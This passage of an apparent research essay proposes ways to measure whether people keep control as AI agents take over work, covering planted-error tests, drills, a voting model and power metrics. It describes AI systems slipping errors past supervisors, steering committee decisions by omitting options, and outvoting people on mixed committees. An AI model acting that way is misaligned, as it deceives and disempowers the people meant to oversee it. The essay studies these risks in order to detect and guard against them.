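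The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with users. An artist who can produce the picture she had in mind controls her tools, while one who types prompts and keeps the best result is working more like a curator. A count of AI-generated pictures wouldn't distinguish them, but interviews probably would. Interviews won't reveal everything, however, since Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings to the conversations that led to them.

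### Rival predictions

A measurement can help settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different results from it.

| Observable | Delegation predicts | Loss of control predicts | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People change what they want | Results change to match | Results stay much the same | A few tests of single agents |
| Someone plants errors in agents' work | Supervisors catch most of the costly ones | Supervisors confidently approve them | Small studies, mostly of programming |
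| An office switches off its agents for a drill | Staff restore essential work before the delay does serious harm | Staff can't restore it in time, or managers won't risk the drill | Some on pilots and doctors, hardly any on offices |
| Taxes shift from wages to capital | Policy follows public opinion as closely as before | Policy follows public opinion less closely | Oil states, but no case involving AI |
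| People see the options an agent left out | They seldom prefer one of them | They often prefer one they hadn't known about | Simulated markets |
| People review AI recommendations | They overrule the bad ones | They approve good and bad alike | Companies have records but publish few |

Results for the same person can differ from row to row. A shopper's agent might follow every new instruction while her government gives her less and less attention. Data are also scarcest for governments and other institutions, which matter most to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

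*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how little influence people have at a given time from how likely they are never to regain it. In the table, planted errors and changed wishes test people's present influence, and a drill tests whether they could regain it.

### When people change their minds

Control depends on what would happen if someone's goals changed, so the most direct test is to change the goals and see whether the results follow. Suppose a shopper's agent has bought the cheapest camera, which scores 4 out of 10 for ease of repair. She now decides that repairs matter most, and the best camera within her budget scores 9. If her agent replaces the old one with a camera that scores 8, it has achieved four of the five possible points, or 80%. In general, the score is

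(new result − old result) / (best available result − old result).

The score means little unless it is compared with how she would have done by herself. If she would have found only a camera that scores 6, or 40%, the agent has increased her control. If she would have found the best one, the agent has reduced her control over this goal, though she may think the time saved is worth it. Participants in Project Deal who asked for tougher bargaining would have scored close to zero on that wish, since asking made no measurable difference to their prices.

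At the scale of humanity, Chin and colleagues describe control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. Nobody can randomly change what a whole country wants, but public opinion changes by itself, and researchers can check whether policy follows. To test the effect of the tax base, they could compare many countries over time and estimate

Δ*P* = *a* + *b*Δ*O* + *c*(Δ*O* × *K*),

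where Δ*O* is a change in public opinion, Δ*P* is the later change in policy, and *K* is the share of tax revenue that comes from capital instead of wages. The effect of opinion on policy is then *b* + *cK*. If *b* is 0.6 and *c* is zero, a one-point change in opinion moves policy by 0.6 points whatever the government taxes. If *c* is −0.5, the effect is 0.5 points when capital provides a fifth of revenue and 0.2 when it provides four-fifths. Delegation predicts that *c* is near zero, while loss of control predicts that it is clearly negative.

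In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues also expect displacement to weaken citizens' leverage. They acknowledge that governments already respond unequally to different groups, so the evidence would have to show a decline in responsiveness, not just a low level. Researchers would also need representative polls, because AI has made letters and public comments a poor guide to how much people care.

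Governments change their taxes slowly, so the test would take many years even with good polls. Some governments tax capital more because voters want them to, which would make a shift towards capital look harmless. As with the oil states, a reassuring result would also come from countries that still needed most of their workers.

### Planted errors

Tests of supervisors can give answers much sooner. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in some tasks, and in others it introduced either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread evidence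 that did.

The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some checked the AI's work less after it had done well for a while. Others deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, which is sensible delegation. A fair test should therefore include planted errors that would have serious consequences if missed.

A test of human oversight should also measure supervisors' accuracy directly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that surveyed its supervisors after installing such a display might conclude that oversight had improved even if their accuracy had not.

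A firm can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones its supervisors miss. Suppose it plants 100 errors among 10,000 tasks, and the supervisors catch 70 of them along with 35 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 70% rate, there were about 50 real errors and they missed about 15. If they catch real errors at half that rate, there were about 100 and they missed about 65.

Real errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents trained on human judgements will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice, because training removes the others. If so, planted-error tests would overstate how well supervisors catch real errors. In three real laboratory experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human team member detected only 12%, 12%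 and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. A low human share is therefore not alarming in itself, provided the rest are caught.

The same method works on AI checkers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. In the seven errors that every reviewer missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every error but be useless.

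Another useful measure is how much of an agent's work people must check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That difference would be 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks, and accuracy alone would not show it.

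Errors that staff notice may still go uncorrected. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that staff may stay silent for fear of liability, or that their organisation may respond slowly to a problem they correctly identify. The test should therefore continue until someone corrects the error or the deadline for correcting it passes.

### Reclaiming drills

A firm can test whether it could take work back from AI agents by doing so for a few days. Similarly, Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down some of its own servers at random, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. The 19 days when developers lost access to Claude Fable 5 were an unplanned and weaker test, because most of them switched to another model. This showed that they could replace an agent but didn't test whether they could work without one.

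A benefits office might receive 1,000 claims a day and normally have agents decide them. In a drill without the agents, its staff decide 200 a day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. After five days it reaches 4,000 claims, and a new claimant would wait 20 days. If claimants can't safely wait longer than that, the office has five days to find more staff or restore the agents. It can keep control with far fewer staff than it had before it used agents, but only if it can bring in and brief more people within those five days.

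An office might pass the drill today because its staff learned the work before it adopted agents. It would need to repeat the drill as those people retire, and record how newer employees perform. A drill announced months ahead could also test how well the office prepares for drills more than how well it copes with a failure.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. They say restoring it requires keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. They base this recommendation on a model, developed at the policy research organisation RAND, of how people could lose power over collective decisions.

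### The RAND model

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Its main concept is the decisive coalition. A set of voters is decisive if, whenever all of them prefer one option to another, the whole group's ranking puts that option higher, however everyone else votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this formal definition, and *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) restates it. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

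Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways in which AI can erode human agency:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power and join the deciding groups.
- AI agenda control: AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

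For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows who belongs to these coalitions as AI systems replace people.

| People | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
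| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a committee of three people and two AI systems, the people can still decide anything if they all agree, and the AI systems can decide nothing alone. If an AI system replaces one more person, the three AI systems can decide without the two people, who then need an AI system's vote to get anything done. A decision still takes a coalition of three, so only the metric for coalition composition detects the change. The metric for coalition size would detect a different change, such as cutting the committee from five members to three, after which two could decide.

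Counting members assumes that they vote independently, but two copies of the same AI model may always vote together. In a group of three people and two such copies, the copies win a majority vote if even one person agrees with them. If each person and the pair vote at random, the pair is on the winning side 87.5% of the time and each person 62.5%. An audit should therefore measure how often AI members agree as well as how many there are.

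Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. If every decision needed at least one person's vote, the three AI systems could no longer act alone. But the rule would give no protection if that person approved everything, so it would work best alongside planted errors.

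In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This resembles a dictatorship, but the definition does not specify who belongs to the coalition. An absolute monarch fits it without any AI, and so does a five-member committee whose decisions must be unanimous, even though each member can block any decision. The end state therefore indicates human disempowerment only if people are absent from the coalition or have no real choice within it.

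In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason requires AI systems to hold formal power, so the other two could apply to the benefits office.

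### When AI chooses the options

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options an AI system has left out. Counting votes can't detect it. Suppose a town committee has five human members, so all ten minimal coalitions are human, and an AI system only prepares the agenda. The town could build a park, a library or a road. Two members prefer the park, then the library, then the road. Two prefer the library, then the road, then the park. The fifth prefers the road, then the park, then the library.

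| Plans on the agenda | Winner | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Park and library | Park | 3 to 2 |
| Library and road | Library | 4 to 1 |
| Road and park | Road | 3 to 2 |

The AI system can get any of the three plans adopted, without voting or lying, by choosing which one to leave out. A human majority supports every result.

An auditor could have someone independent list all the options for a random sample of decisions, then ask the committee whether it would have preferred one that the AI system omitted. In the town's case, the committee would always say yes, because a majority prefers the omitted plan to whichever plan wins. But the same would be true if a human clerk had chosen the agenda, so the auditor needs to compare the AI system's agendas with a clerk's and check whether the system's omissions repeatedly favour the same interests. Using another AI system to find the missing options may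 not be enough, because every reviewer in Litvak's test missed the omissions.

### Counting the goals a person could achieve

Researchers have also tried to measure power without reference to votes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure takes many possible goals, works out how well an actor could do on each by always making the best choice, and averages the results. In a simple case, each available outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, and the actor can pick the best of *k* outcomes. The average is then

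*k* / (*k* + 1),

which is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine. Turner and colleagues used their measure to study when AI agents would benefit from keeping their options open, but it can also describe people's options.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to using such measures for people. If an AI gives someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't explain the buttons, she isn't particularly empowered. But if the remote has 1,000 buttons, the formula gives her almost the maximum score, because it assumes she presses the right one. A reader of the post adds that someone who writes sound waves in a programming language could in principle produce any sound, but a piano gives most composers more power.

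Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, answer the objection by counting the goals that people would actually achieve, given what they know and how well they choose. In their preferred version, a person's power in bits is

*W* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *p*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where *p*<sub>*g*</sub> is the chance that she would achieve goal *g* if she wanted it, and Σ adds up all the possible goals. Squaring the chances favours reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

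Suppose a person has a remote with eight buttons, each of which produces a different outcome. If the buttons are labeled, she can get any outcome she wants for certain and has 3 bits of power. If she can only narrow each outcome down to two buttons, she has 1 bit. If she has to guess among all eight, she has −3 bits. An AI agent designed to increase this measure of power would have a reason to label the buttons.

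More options can also reduce power. Suppose a shopper is 20 times as likely to pick the product she wants as any one of the others. With five products, she picks it 83% of the time and has 1.8 bits of power. Her power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 products. With 100, she picks it only 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits. The peak at 19 follows from a result in Heitzig and Potham's later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which predicts that an AI agent using the measure would avoid overwhelming people with choices.

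The measure can therefore distinguish between two shopping agents with identical adoption figures. An agent that always found the right product among 100 would raise the shopper's power from 1.5 to 6.6 bits, while one that bought the same product whatever she asked for would reduce it to zero.

An average can still hide a loss, because two people with 3 bits of power each have the same average as a pair in which one has 6 and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with little power. With one setting, the equal pair gets a combined score of 2 and the unequal pair about zero.

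However, the measure treats all goals as equally important. A choice among 1,000 toothpastes counts as about 10 bits, while the power to decide a referendum single-handedly would count as one bit. Researchers also need to specify the possible goals and predict how people would behave if they had each one. Heitzig and Potham demonstrate the measure on small invented cases and leave methods for larger ones to future work. For now, the measure is more useful for comparing two agents on the same task than for tracking changes across a country.

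### Existing trackers

Current trackers mostly measure proxies for human control. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators and news about AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, with gradual disempowerment explicitly in mind. But people who expect delegation and people who expect loss of control both predict that this influence will grow, so its growth doesn't show which is happening.

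*The AI Power Disparity Index*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a single index of how power is distributed among the groups that build, use or are affected by AI. It could show whether AI companies are gaining power relative to everyone else, which adoption figures can't. But in a single number, a gain in one kind of power can cancel out a loss in another, so the index might not change if users gained cheaper services but lost the ability to change provider.

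Anthropic's conversation data come closest to measuring individual people. Its researchers recorded distorted beliefs, values and actions, along with four conditions that made these distortions more likely as they grew more severe. In their severe forms, vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 conversations, emotional attachment to the chatbot in one in 1,200, dependence in one in 2,500, and treating the chatbot as an authority in one in 3,900. These conditions could serve as early warnings if researchers followed the same people across many sessions, as Anthropic recommends.

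RAND is developing "agency audits", which would examine, before or during a new AI model's use, how the model affects human decision-making. Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Override rates, like approval rates, are hard to interpret alone, so auditors would also need to plant some wrong recommendations.

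According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised. None of these trackers does either task yet.

### Two feasible studies

The first proposed study would test whether people's purchases still follow their wishes when an agent shops for them. Researchers would randomly assign half of 1,200 adults to shop for themselves and half to use an agent in the same online shop. Each person would receive two briefs in random order, such as finding the cheapest suitable product and finding the one that is easiest to repair, and would earn a bonus for meeting each. The researchers would make the agent depart from the brief in one purchase in five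 and give a plausible reason. Participants could reject any purchase, so the researchers could count missed errors and false alarms.

With 600 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point difference in the share who met the second brief. If agent users met that brief less often, missed most of the costly departures and were just as confident as the others, that would count against the delegation view. If they met it at least as often and caught most of the departures, that would count against the loss-of-control view. The researchers should also record time, since an agent that gets the same result in a tenth of the time benefits its user.

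The agent has to stay the same throughout the experiment, because an update could change its behaviour. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials of AI use. The paper describes shared libraries of standard tasks and systems that track versions as emerging solutions to the problems of such trials. With these, researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of agents and see whether control was rising or falling.

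The other study would test whether organisations can take work back from agents. It needs 80 insurance or benefits offices that have used agents for routine claims for at least a year and have records from before. Half, chosen at random, would have staff decide claims without agents for one day a month. After a year, every office would hold an unannounced three-day drill in which staff decided claims without seeing the agents' decisions. The agents would keep working in the background so that no claimant had to wait. Independent experts would then judge how many claims the staff had decided correctly, compared with the office's record before it had agents.

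If results typically varied between offices by about 20 percentage points, 40 offices in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. The results would weaken the loss-of-control view if even the offices without practice could restore essential work before delays did serious harm, and the delegation view if most offices failed, including those that had practised. The results should also include offices that refused to take part, because a manager's fear of switching off the agents for three days is some evidence of loss of control.

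If the offices with practice succeeded and the others failed, both views would need to change. People could keep the ability to take work back by spending about a twentieth of their working time on practice, but they would lose it under ordinary delegation unless somebody paid for that practice.
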